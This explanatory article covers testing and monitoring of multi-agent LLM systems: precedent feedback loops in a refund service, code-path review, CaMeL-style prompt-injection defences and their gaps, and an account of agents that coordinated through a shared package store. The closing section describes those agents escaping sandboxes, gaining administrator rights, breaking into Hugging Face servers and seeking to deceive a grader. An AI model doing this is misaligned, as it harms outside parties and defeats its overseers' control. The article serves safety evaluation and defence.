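# Evaluating emergent behaviour in probabilistic, stateful AI systems: simulation, distributional testing and monitoring

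## How chance, memory and interaction produce behaviour that nobody wrote

Emergent behaviour in an AI system arises from interaction among the system's components and does not appear when engineers test each component alone. It matters most in products where a language model, besides answering questions, looks up records, calls other software, keeps notes and passes work to other models. Such a product can start paying out money it should have kept, even though every line of its code does what the programmers intended. Guidance written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes such a breakdown as emerging "not from a single bug, but from the system's interconnected structure".

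A security review of the code can establish which actions a program permits. To estimate how often the running system will take them, engineers can simulate the whole system, test the distribution of its behaviour over many runs, and monitor it once it is in use. Research on these methods is young and uneven. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agent systems and found 105 mainly about how agents behave on their tasks, but only 14 mainly about whether that behaviour stays acceptable over time.

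### A language model in a loop

An agent is a program that acts, observes the effect and uses that observation to choose its next action. In the agents discussed here, a large language model (LLM), a network trained to continue text, chooses the action. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles a prompt from the instructions, the task and anything it fetches from memory, then sends the prompt to the model. If the reply requests a tool, such as a database query, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. In most such agents the model's parameters stay fixed between tasks, so anything carried over from one task to the next is stored outside the model, in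 memory that the harness reads and writes.

This example of a refund service for an online shop is invented, including its numbers. An intake agent reads the customer's message and collects the order details, a decision agent approves or refuses the refund under the company's policy, and a payment agent sends the money. Together the agents have 12 tools, make about 20 tool calls per case and handle 5,000 cases a day. They also share a store of notes on past cases. After each case, the decision agent adds a short record of the request and the outcome. Before each new decision, it reads the records of similar cases and treats past approvals as precedent. The designers wanted this because it gives similar customers similar treatment.

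"Component" here means any part of the system with its own behaviour: a model, an agent, a tool, the note store, the scheduler that assigns cases, and the customers too.

One source of chance is the model itself. It computes a probability for every candidate for the next word or fragment of a word, and the software draws one. The same borderline request can therefore be refused on one run and approved on the next. Engineers can turn the sampling temperature, which controls how random the draw is, down to nearly zero, but other sources of variation remain. A courier's tracking page changes between two calls, or a tool times out and the model has to plan around it. Mirto and colleagues name tool availability and this kind of contingent planning, alongside the model's own randomness, as reasons why one starting point leads to different outcomes. Outcomes can also depend on timing, because when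 the service handles two similar cases at once, the record of one may or may not reach the store before the decision agent reads precedents for the other.

Small amounts of chance add up over a long case. If each of the 20 tool calls independently goes the usual way with probability 0.99, the whole case does so with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. About 900 of the day's 5,000 cases then depart from the usual course at least once, though most of those departures will be harmless.

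The service is also stateful. State is anything that persists from one step or run to the next and can change later behaviour, such as memory, files, caches and queues of waiting work. State that more than one component can read or write, such as the notes, is called shared state. Identical requests on Monday and Friday are processed with different notes, so they are not repetitions of the same experiment, even if nobody has changed the code in between.

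### States, actions and trajectories

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, a system for monitoring agents as they run, give a compact way to write all this down. They model an agent and its surroundings as a stochastic transition system. Let s stand for the complete state at one moment and u for an action. The agent picks action u with probability π(u | s), and the world responds by moving to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, u). Summing over the actions gives the chance of getting from one state to the next:

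P(s′ | s) = Σᵤ π(u | s) · T(s′ | s, u)

A trajectory records, in order, the states that one run passed through and the actions and messages that led from each state to the next. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, π(u₁ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, u₁) · π(u₂ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, u₂) and so on. The probability of an unwanted event is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that contain it. There are too many trajectories to compute this sum by listing them. With 12 tools and 20 calls, there are 12²⁰ possible sequences of tool use, about 4 × 10²¹, even without counting the different inputs each call could take.

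Wang, Poskitt and colleagues therefore reduce the state to a few yes-or-no facts that matter for safety and estimate the transition probabilities by counting transitions. In their household-robot example, the facts include whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. From the state "stove off, robot in kitchen", 31 of 184 transitions led to "stove on", which gives a probability of 16.85%.

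The state can be made smaller, but the formula for P(s′ | s) holds only if s still contains everything that affects the next step, including memory. If an engineer describes the refund service by the current case alone and leaves out the notes, the measured transition probabilities will shift from week to week, and nothing in the model will explain why. A test that always begins with an empty store samples trajectories from a single starting state, which the live service leaves on its first day and never returns to.

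### Two meanings of "emergent"

Under the working definition, behaviour is emergent if it appears in the whole system but not in tests of the components alone. Philosophers have a stricter notion. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997), which discusses chaos theory and artificial life, seeks to define emergence without mystery. It considers a system made of small parts, with a rule that fixes how the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule and the outside conditions "but only by simulation", which means applying the rule repeatedly and observing the result.

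His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. One starting pattern of five live cells, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly and throws off smaller moving shapes. Even with the rule fully known, as far as anyone knew the only way to find out whether the pattern would grow for ever was to run it. Running it shows that it settles after 1,103 steps.

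The definition covers systems that involve chance. Bedau counts each random event as another outside condition, so anyone with a record of the draws can still derive the outcome by replaying them. For cases without a record, he gives the example of starting the Game of Life from many random grids and counting how many soon produce a glider (a small pattern that travels). The result is a probabilistic law about random grids. He holds that such laws can generally be found only by observing many runs.

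Bedau contrasts weak emergence with strong emergence, in which the whole acquires causal powers that do not come from its parts, an idea he finds "uncomfortably like magic". *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection, which it credits to Wilson, that a definition based on what we cannot derive describes only the limits of our knowledge, not a fact about the world. Bedau had claimed otherwise, arguing that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute, because whether a shortcut is impossible or merely unknown, they have to run the system to learn what it does.

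Machine-learning researchers also use "emergent" to describe an ability that appears suddenly in larger models and is absent from smaller ones. Testing a model on its own can reveal such an ability. Emergent behaviour in a system can arise without a new ability or a larger model. The two need different tests, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance does not distinguish them. One short passage covers both capabilities that designers did not program and interactions between agents that become unstable.

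### Precedent as a feedback loop

In the refund service the unwanted behaviour is an out-of-policy approval, a refund that the company's policy forbids. Divide time into rounds, each long enough for the notes that the decision agent consults to turn over once, and let p(t) be the share of cases in round t that end in such an approval. Suppose it follows

p(t+1) = a + b · p(t), with a = 0.01 and b = 0.9.

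The constant a is the rate at which the decision agent makes the mistake without precedent. The constant b measures the effect of precedent. Each extra percentage point of out-of-policy approvals in one round adds 0.9 of a point in the next. Empty notes correspond to p(0) = 0, so a test with empty notes shows a rate of 1%. Testers assessing the decision agent on its own for release would report that figure.

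The live service then begins to read its own past. Of every 100 unprompted mistakes, 90 recur in the next round through precedent, 81 in the round after, and so on. Adding up the series gives

p(t) = a(1 − bᵗ)/(1 − b),

which approaches a/(1 − b) = 10%. In the long run each unprompted mistake accounts for ten bad approvals, itself included.

| Round | Out-of-policy share of cases | Number per 5,000 cases |
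|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 5 | 4.1% | 205 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 326 |
| 20 | 8.8% | 439 |
| 30 | 9.6% | 479 |
| Limit | 10.0% | 500 |

The result is very sensitive to b. The service would settle at 5% if b were 0.8 and at 20% if b were 0.95, while the test with empty notes would show 1% in every case. If b were 1, the rate would keep rising until it reached saturation.

By Bedau's standard, the 10% is not weakly emergent once a and b are known, because we can calculate it from them with a line of algebra. But we can only find b by running the agent with notes in the store. Its value depends on how heavily a particular model relies on notes of a particular form, and it appears in neither the harness code nor the wording of the prompt.

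The tenfold increase in errors comes from the feedback between decisions and notes, in which each decision is recorded and the records influence later decisions. No single component is at fault. The intake agent reports the orders correctly, the store returns exactly the records it received, and the payment agent pays only what the decision agent approved. The decision agent errs in 1% of cases, but halving that rate would only bring the settled rate down to 5%, still ten times the 0.5% that a test would then show. The designers asked for the decision agent to use precedent. Emptying the store reduces errors only temporarily, and ten rounds later the rate is back up to 6.5%.

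### How strongly real agents follow their notes

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents (2026)* calls the general pattern self-reinforcing error and observes that the damage grows over the agent's lifetime. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents (2025)* describes a similar refund case, in which a support agent learns that quick refunds end conversations and starts issuing them reflexively.

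In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each included a history of past actions and the feedback they had received, which was placed in the prompt before a new request. None of the seven models tested acted against the interests of the user or the business without the history, but with it, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in more than 60% of cases. The sampling temperature was 0.1, so random draws are an unlikely explanation. The experiment shows that models follow bad precedent when it is in the prompt. But because the researchers wrote the histories by hand to contain a tempting shortcut, it doesn't show how often an agent would accumulate such precedent by itself.

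In a simulation of 100 rounds of a service agent talking to customers, the agent's behaviour held steady and then collapsed at round 60. Judging by the logs, the cause was one event in the preceding ten rounds, when the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. Each checkpoint used only ten test requests, so the exact shape of the collapse is uncertain, but it looks nothing like the smooth curve of the recurrence. One reason may be that some notes affect behaviour far more than others. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution (2026)* describes replaying an agent's decisions with and without each candidate memory. Most memories hardly changed the choice, and a few changed it a great deal. The constant b averages over both kinds, so it describes a service with thousands of cases a day better than it describes a single agent whose next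 note may be one of the few with a large effect.

A counterpart of b has been measured, and it is lower than 0.9. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that writes database queries, grades its own answers, stores them and retrieves the four most similar ones for each new question. The agent erred on 32% of questions when none of the retrieved memories was a wrong answer marked as right, and on 61% when all of them were. The fitted slope was about 0.38 (the two end points alone would give 0.29). The slope remained when easy, moderate and hard questions were separated. This partly addresses the concern that hard questions resemble each other, so the agent could fail on both the stored and the new question because they are hard, not because of its memory.

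With b at 0.38, the refund service would settle at 1.6%. The tenfold increase therefore depends on numbers constructed to make the mechanism clear, and a designer should not expect it by default. The database agent did have a feedback loop, though. Of the memories it trusted, 42% were wrong, compared with 28% in a calculation without feedback and 45% in one with feedback. The inputs to both calculations came from the same run, so the close match is more a check on consistency than a forecast. Design choices also changed the slope. In a reanalysis of the stored runs, it rose from 0.15 when the researchers counted only the nearest memory to 0.44 when they counted eight.

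The form of an agent's notes also affects its behaviour. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers (2026)* found that agents depend reliably on raw records of past runs but often overlook or misread condensed summaries. Full case histories would therefore influence an agent more than general lessons.

If the link is the problem, a remedy has to act on it. A check that kept half of the out-of-policy approvals out of the notes would cut b to about 0.45 and the settled rate to 1.8%. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested such checks in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, mostly on GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken. An agent that answers questions about health records scored 17% with a fixed memory of correct examples, 13% when it stored everything it did, and 39% when it stored only answers that matched the known correct ones. A live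 service has no known correct answers to compare with. When another LLM did the checking, the health-records agent still scored 31%, but a driving agent scored 37%, below the 41% it scored with a fixed memory.

A model that checks the work of similar models tends to miss the mistakes it would make itself. In separate tests on factual questions, Asadolahi and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, and the larger GPT-5.4 marked 41% of its own. Instructions do not fully solve the problem either. When Shao and colleagues told their models to treat memories as reference material and decide independently, the average rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

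Deleting bad notes may leave the error in place. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe "error reproduction", in which a faulty rule shapes a run, the agent stores the record of that run, and it later derives the same rule from the record, even if someone has since deleted the original. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. In the refund service, this would happen if a clerk removed a bad precedent from the notes but the approvals based on it stayed in the store as precedents.

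## What code-path security review can and cannot establish

Suppose the shop hires security reviewers before it launches the refund service. They would review it much as they would any other online service, and most of their findings would be useful. They would mainly use code-path analysis, which means tracing the routes that control and data can take through a program's code to work out what the program can do. Their review would not reveal that the service will reach a 10% error rate.

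### The steps of a review

The reviewers start with a threat model, a list of what needs protecting, who might attack it and where they can reach the system. For the refund service, the list would include the payment account, the customers' data and the message box, through which any customer can send text to a model. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises operators to draw on current catalogues of attacks on agents, such as those of the OWASP GenAI Security Project and MITRE ATLAS. The resulting set of attacks to defend against would probably omit the precedent loop, because it has no attacker. Finding the loop takes a separate analysis of the hazards that arise between components.

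In a control-flow graph, each node is a stretch of code that runs straight through, and each arrow is a jump that the program can make from one stretch to another. If every route to the payment call passes through a check that the order exists, then no run of the program can pay out on an invented order, even a run that nobody has tried.

The graph does not show where the data came from, so reviewers mark each place where outside text enters as a source and each operation that bad input could make harmful as a sink, then trace the data from sources to sinks. In the refund service, the customer's message is a source, and the database query and the payment call are sinks. A route that lets the message reach the query without passing through code that makes it harmless is a flaw. If reviewers can show that no such route exists, they have established that an attacker's message cannot reach the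 query without first being made harmless.

A dependency scan checks a system's libraries and outside components against public records of known flaws. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a software bill of materials (an inventory of components) and a registry of components from trusted suppliers. A clean scan means that those versions have no published flaws. It is little evidence of how the system will behave, because a supplier can replace the model behind an unchanged interface without affecting the scan's result.

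Finally, penetration testers try to break in. A successful attempt shows that there is a hole, but if they fail, the shop knows only that these testers found none in the time they had. Testing an agent one message at a time gives especially weak evidence. Ma, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASEval* that a harmful aim can be absent from every individual prompt and response and take shape only through stored state and actions spread over several turns.

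### When a model chooses the branch

In an ordinary program, the condition for each branch is written in the code. A reviewer who reads "refuse if more than 30 days have passed since purchase" can work out which orders will be refused. At the main branch point in an agent's harness, the code reads the model's reply and either runs the tool it names or returns the final answer. With 12 tools, that makes 13 branches. The branch taken in a given case depends on the model's parameters, not on a condition in the code. Nobody can read those parameters as a set of rules, so the reviewer has to treat every branch as possible every time.

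Over 20 calls, that leaves all of the roughly 3.8 × 10²¹ tool sequences possible. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need about 120,000 years. Analysts avoid listing them by merging all the routes that reach the same point in the program and working out what could be true there. The merged graph of the refund service is small, a loop around a 13-way fork. A careful merge misses no violations, though it may include routes that no real run would take. This makes the number of sequences manageable, but the analysis can only answer "can happen" or "cannot happen", which is the main limitation.

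Code-path review can establish that the decision agent is able to approve a refund that the policy forbids, because the harness accepts "approve" as a reply. This finding would be the same whether the agent made the mistake in 10% of cases, 1% of cases or one case in a million, so the review does not measure how often the mistake happens.

Tracing the data through the note store helps a little more. A reviewer will see a loop in which decisions go into the store, the store feeds the next prompt, and the prompt shapes the next decision. But an arrow in a data-flow diagram shows only that text at one end can reach the other, not how far it shifts the decision there. The diagram would look the same with b at 0.1, where errors barely accumulate, and at 0.95, where they grow twentyfold.

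Analysts can attach probabilities to the arrows, as Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did for their household robot. These probabilities come from recorded runs, so the result is behavioural evidence even though it looks like a graph of the program.

### Five mismatches, and a count of the literature

Mirto and colleagues place this difficulty in a wider pattern. They name five points at which the assumptions of component-focused testing fit agents badly.

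| Mismatch | What component-focused testing assumes | What happens with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Determinacy | Repeating a test gives the same or a predictably equivalent result | One starting state leads to different trajectories |
| Decomposition | Evidence about components, plus a bounded set of integration tests, supports claims about the system | Failures often arise across planner, memory, tools, users and other agents |
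| Specification | Engineers can state requirements as input–output properties or interface contracts | Goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context |
| Environment | Stable test fixtures can stand in for operating conditions | Outside services, data and people's responses keep changing |
| Temporal | Testers establish correctness before release | Behaviour drifts with memory, updates and changing workflows |

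The table describes a simplified kind of testing. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that good classical practice never assumed that sound parts make a sound whole, and that evidence about whole trajectories from deployed agents is scarce. The precedent loop falls under both decomposition and time, since it needs several components and several rounds. The specification mismatch may matter most for code-path analysis, because proving that no route ends in an out-of-policy approval requires a definition of "out of policy" that a program can evaluate.

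Of the 262 papers in the survey, 105 are behavioural and 14 are temporal, so researchers have not spread their effort evenly over these problems. Mirto and colleagues state several limits on these counts. They classified papers without grading their quality, so a high count doesn't show that the methods work. One reviewer did all the screening, and nobody checked a sample of the rejected papers. A second reader, who labelled the included papers independently, put 10 rather than 14 in the temporal group. About half the records came from one engineering database, IEEE Xplore, through a query that used the survey's own categories as search terms.

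Temporal work remains the smallest group, or ties for smallest, under almost every alternative count in the survey. The exception is the count that separates security against attackers from other safety work, which leaves security with only 2 papers from before 2025. Temporal work made up 7 of the 53 papers from before 2025 and 7 of the 209 since. The gap is therefore largely a result of the recent surge in agent benchmarks, and the survey cannot show whether it will last.

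### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Code-path review can establish only whether an action is possible, but that is very valuable when the action is impossible. If the decision agent has no credentials for the payment system, no prompt, precedent or random variation in the model's output will make it send money. The shop could also code the payment tool to allow one refund per case and block any refund above $50 unless a person approves it. With 5,000 cases a day, automatic refunds could then never exceed $250,000 a day, even if the model approved everything. A reviewer can establish this from a few lines of code without running the model.

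The Australian Cyber Security Centre relies heavily on limits of this kind, recommending the minimum privileges for each task, separate domains for high-risk agents, and no write access to logs. It also warns that a system that checks permissions only at start-up, not at each call, lets an attacker exploit an approval that should have lapsed. Isolation also has to cover every channel, because a package repository that several separated agents can write to connects them again.

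Withholding permissions is a coarse control for the refund service, which has to both read strangers' text and pay out money. Information-flow control restricts the combination by labelling each piece of data with its origin and limiting what data with that label may influence. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a prominent example for agents called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user.

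Willison (2025) explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The design extends a pattern he had proposed two years earlier and uses two models. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a short program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads the outside data but cannot call any tools. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which.

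For example, a user might request "find Bob's address in my last email and send him a reminder". The program fetches the email, uses the quarantined model to extract the address, and passes the address to the sending tool. Text hidden in the email cannot add a step, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched anything. The hidden text could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. But the interpreter tracks that the address came from an email, and a policy attached to the sending tool can require a recipient the user already trusts, or require the user's approval before sending.

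The fixed program keeps the agent's tool calls within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Because the plan is a program, reviewers can analyse its paths before it runs, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) automates this analysis. Its system converts each plan into a finite set of states and passes it to a model checker, a program that examines every state the plan can reach. The checker can enforce an order of events, for example that no agent disconnects a computer from the network before a responder has approved it. If a plan fails, the checker returns the path that breaks the rule, and the privileged model tries to repair the plan. The conversion treats each loop as a free choice between repeating and exiting, so the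 checker may reject safe plans.

CaMeL would do little about the precedent loop. A CaMeL program for refunds would use the quarantined model to decide whether a case qualifies, and pay if the answer is yes. If that model reads past approvals along with the case, they can bias its answer. Control-flow integrity allows this because the plan includes both paying and refusing from the start. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "branch steering" for attacks that manipulate which planned branch a program takes. In one of the paper's attacks, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement sends an agent down a branch its planner had written for real cookie notices.

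The shop could add a policy that forbids payments from depending on the notes at all. That would set b to zero by design, but it would also remove the reason for keeping notes.

### What the guarantee costs

Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can still complete vary widely. Many come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks into which testers can plant attacks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) quotes an early figure of 67%, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other agents. Later tests by other groups produced much lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of the released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports almost the same completion rate, and *Kairos* (2026) reports a rate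 below 50%.

All three papers promote a competing defence, so the researchers had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. Its performance depends a good deal on the set-up. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions lack this, which would put CaMeL at a disadvantage. Peters-Gill and colleagues added it for their tests, as the original evaluation had.

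Their results are probably the best guide to how much task completion current models lose under CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four others, putting every agent under CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. More capable models seem to cope better with planning without seeing tool outputs.

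But these agents ran without data policies, so the figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that enabling CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking suite. Adding a defence against a swapped address may therefore reduce task completion at least as much as defending against an added step does.

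The design's drawbacks also grow when the task is hard to foresee. Foerster and colleagues applied it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner had to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and pages it had never seen, and its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected agents. *Kairos* excludes CaMeL from its open-ended tasks because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

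### Guarantees that fail to add up

A security guarantee that is sound for each agent may not hold for a system of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three GPT-5.2 agents, each running under CaMeL. A user asked the orchestrating agent to send Julie a summary of all job applicants on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed the same plans as they would have without the attack. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent, which treats such messages as instructions from its user. The notification agent's privileged model therefore treated the planted instruction as trusted and wrote a plan with an extra step that emailed the data out.

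They call this boundary laundering, and prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents with an untrusted tool is vulnerable to it if the agents can pass tool results to one another. In the refund service, this could happen when the intake agent forwards a customer's words to the decision agent.

The proposed remedy splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of data values, and the receiving planner sees only the instruction. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks per model, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with split messages. On AssetOpsBench, splitting messages reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points.

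Garby and colleagues found gaps inside a single agent as well. In one example, a program leaves a variable untouched when an account balance is high and overwrites it otherwise. CaMeL raises a variable's secrecy label only on the branch that the program takes, so the untouched variable stays public and its value reveals that the balance is high. Garby and colleagues responded with a small programming language for agents and a computer-checked proof of noninterference, which means roughly that changing the secret inputs cannot change the probabilities of any public output, except through whether the program finishes. The proof holds for any model, so relying on it doesn't require measuring the model's probabilities.

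### Hard limits or statistical evidence

Willison thinks safety against attackers has to rest on guarantees of this sort. He considers a filter that catches 99% of attacks useless because attackers will look for the other 1%, so in application security "99% is a failing grade". Tests only sample from the attacks that testers thought of, and an adaptive attacker will look for others.

In the experiments with split messages, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks both with the full defence and with no CaMeL at all. The result without CaMeL covers only those particular attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading it as immunity to stronger ones. The result with the full defence is also supported by an argument from the design. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that a defence can stop every attack while making the agent much less useful. With a filter that ships with AgentDojo, no attack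 succeeded in 576 runs, but the agent completed only 25% of its tasks, compared with 87% undefended.

A useful system, however, needs permissions it could misuse. Tallam and Miller observe that a sandbox which lets an agent send email will not stop it from sending the wrong email. They propose checking each call more finely, including where its data came from. This works for email addresses but not for the refund service, where no permission allows the decision agent to approve the right refunds while preventing it from approving the wrong ones.

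Code can enforce some of the refund policy, such as a 30-day window or a price cap. The shop bought a model to handle the rest, such as judging whether a story about a damaged parcel is credible. If engineers could write a program that recognised every correct approval, the shop would not need the model. Foerster and colleagues find a similar limit with clicks on a screen. Because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could refer to, they conclude that defences against branch steering there "will necessarily be probabilistic".

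Much of this dispute depends on who chooses the inputs. Willison's argument is very strong when an attacker chooses them, because an attacker looks for the worst case, and an average error rate over ordinary cases is little help in predicting that. Nobody steers the precedent loop, whose inputs are ordinary customers' requests. There, the shop most needs to know whether the rate will be 1% or 10%.

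The two kinds of evidence are also useful together. With the $50 cap, losses from bad approvals cannot exceed $250,000 a day. That ceiling is certain, but it is much too loose for the shop to judge whether the service is worth running. The shop can judge that from an estimated rate of bad approvals, since a 10% rate costs at most $25,000 a day and a 1% rate at most $2,500. If the estimate is badly wrong, the ceiling still limits the loss.

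Statistical evidence is never proof, but even a proof covers only a description of the system, and that description can be wrong. *The Same Zero* reports a gate that looked for the destination of each tool call in fields with names such as "recipient" and "to". AgentDojo's email tool calls its fields "recipients", "cc" and "bcc", which were not on the list. Hard limits have the advantage that once someone notices such a gap, an engineer can close it by adding the missing names, whereas a model that misjudges one case in a hundred has no comparable repair.

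### Whether non-determinism is anything new

Distributed software is also nondeterministic, because messages can arrive in different orders, machines can fail halfway through a task, and two processes can race to update the same record. Engineers have tested such systems for decades, so one could argue that agents differ from them only in degree.

Mirto and colleagues grant much of this. They write that testing research has long dealt with non-determinism in concurrent and distributed software, and that engineers who build software to control machinery already know the environment mismatch. But they claim that three properties are new, or at least markedly worse than before. First, agents choose from an open-ended range of actions, so nobody can list the acceptable trajectories in advance. Second, prompts and tool descriptions in ordinary language act as contracts between components, but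 they have no formal specification and can change unnoticed. Third, memory lets changes in behaviour build up within one deployment.

Chance by itself is nothing new, but engineers have often been able to make it irrelevant. In a distributed bank ledger, they require the balance to be correct for every possible order of messages. They can do this because they can read the code that handles each order, and a program can check whether a balance is correct. If an order produces a wrong balance, however rarely, they treat it as a bug and fix it. In the refund service, however, out-of-policy approvals use the same code path as legitimate ones. Engineers can't remove that path without blocking legitimate approvals, so it matters how often the out-of-policy ones occur.

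Conventional systems also have behaviour that reading the code can't settle. For example, whether a burst of repeated requests will overload a server depends on rates, so engineers measure and simulate load. In systems with agents, far more of the important behaviour depends on rates.

Code review would still be insufficient even if each model in the refund service always gave the same reply to the same prompt. Cases would still leave notes that change later prompts, and a reviewer could not tell from the complete harness code whether the decision agent follows one in ten bad precedents or nine in ten.

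## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: isolated agents that began to coordinate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment that should have isolated it from the internet and other agents. But for two months, OpenAI's agents had been leaving notes for one another in a store of software packages that many of them could reach. Unlike in the refund service, real agents changed one another's behaviour through shared state. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives dates for most of the steps.

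### From a stray file to a break-in

The store was Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install software without contacting the public internet, and gave many of its workloads the same credential to access it.

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to get them through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file behind. (OpenAI's table of events dates the first file written by an agent to 20 April, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.) On 12 May, an agent in another run needed a protein database file that it also could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their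 own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board.

A month later agents were using the board during ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. On 26 June agents in that evaluation gained administrator rights over Artifactory. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about network probing. Responders traced it to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Late on 4 July the volume of agent activity brought Artifactory down. OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

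The next day, agents recreated the board by putting their messages in folder names, which required only permission to install packages. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories, using previously unknown software flaws and credentials that people had left exposed online.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer asking about its own data. OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 19 July in response to an alert about unusual identity-related activity linked to Artifactory. On 20 July, 69 days after the first note, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging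 Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

### What 1,200 agents did together

OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on 7 to 13 July. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the main message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly released model GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards.

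The first message on the board came from an agent asking for help with a task it had judged impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, once an agent had confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of board users taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

Most of this effort rested on the agents' mistaken belief that a grader would check their transcripts for how they had obtained their answers. The paper describing the benchmark, which they had read, led them to expect this. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task without solving it, and because OpenAI ran no such check, they could have submitted those answers. Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to deceive the imagined grader, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search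 for clues about how the scoring worked.

Together, the agents achieved some things that none of them could have achieved alone. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it never sees what the scoring program does next. On the board, agents with little budget left agreed to arrange for the others to receive information about the scoring after their own runs had ended, at the risk of failing their own tasks. One of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer.

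Other parts of the behaviour were already present in the individual agents. OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning from one of the research model's training runs and found that they probed off-limits infrastructure more often as training went on. In some cases, training had rewarded them for it. Testing the model on its own could have revealed that tendency, but not the collective behaviour that 1,200 agents would develop from it.

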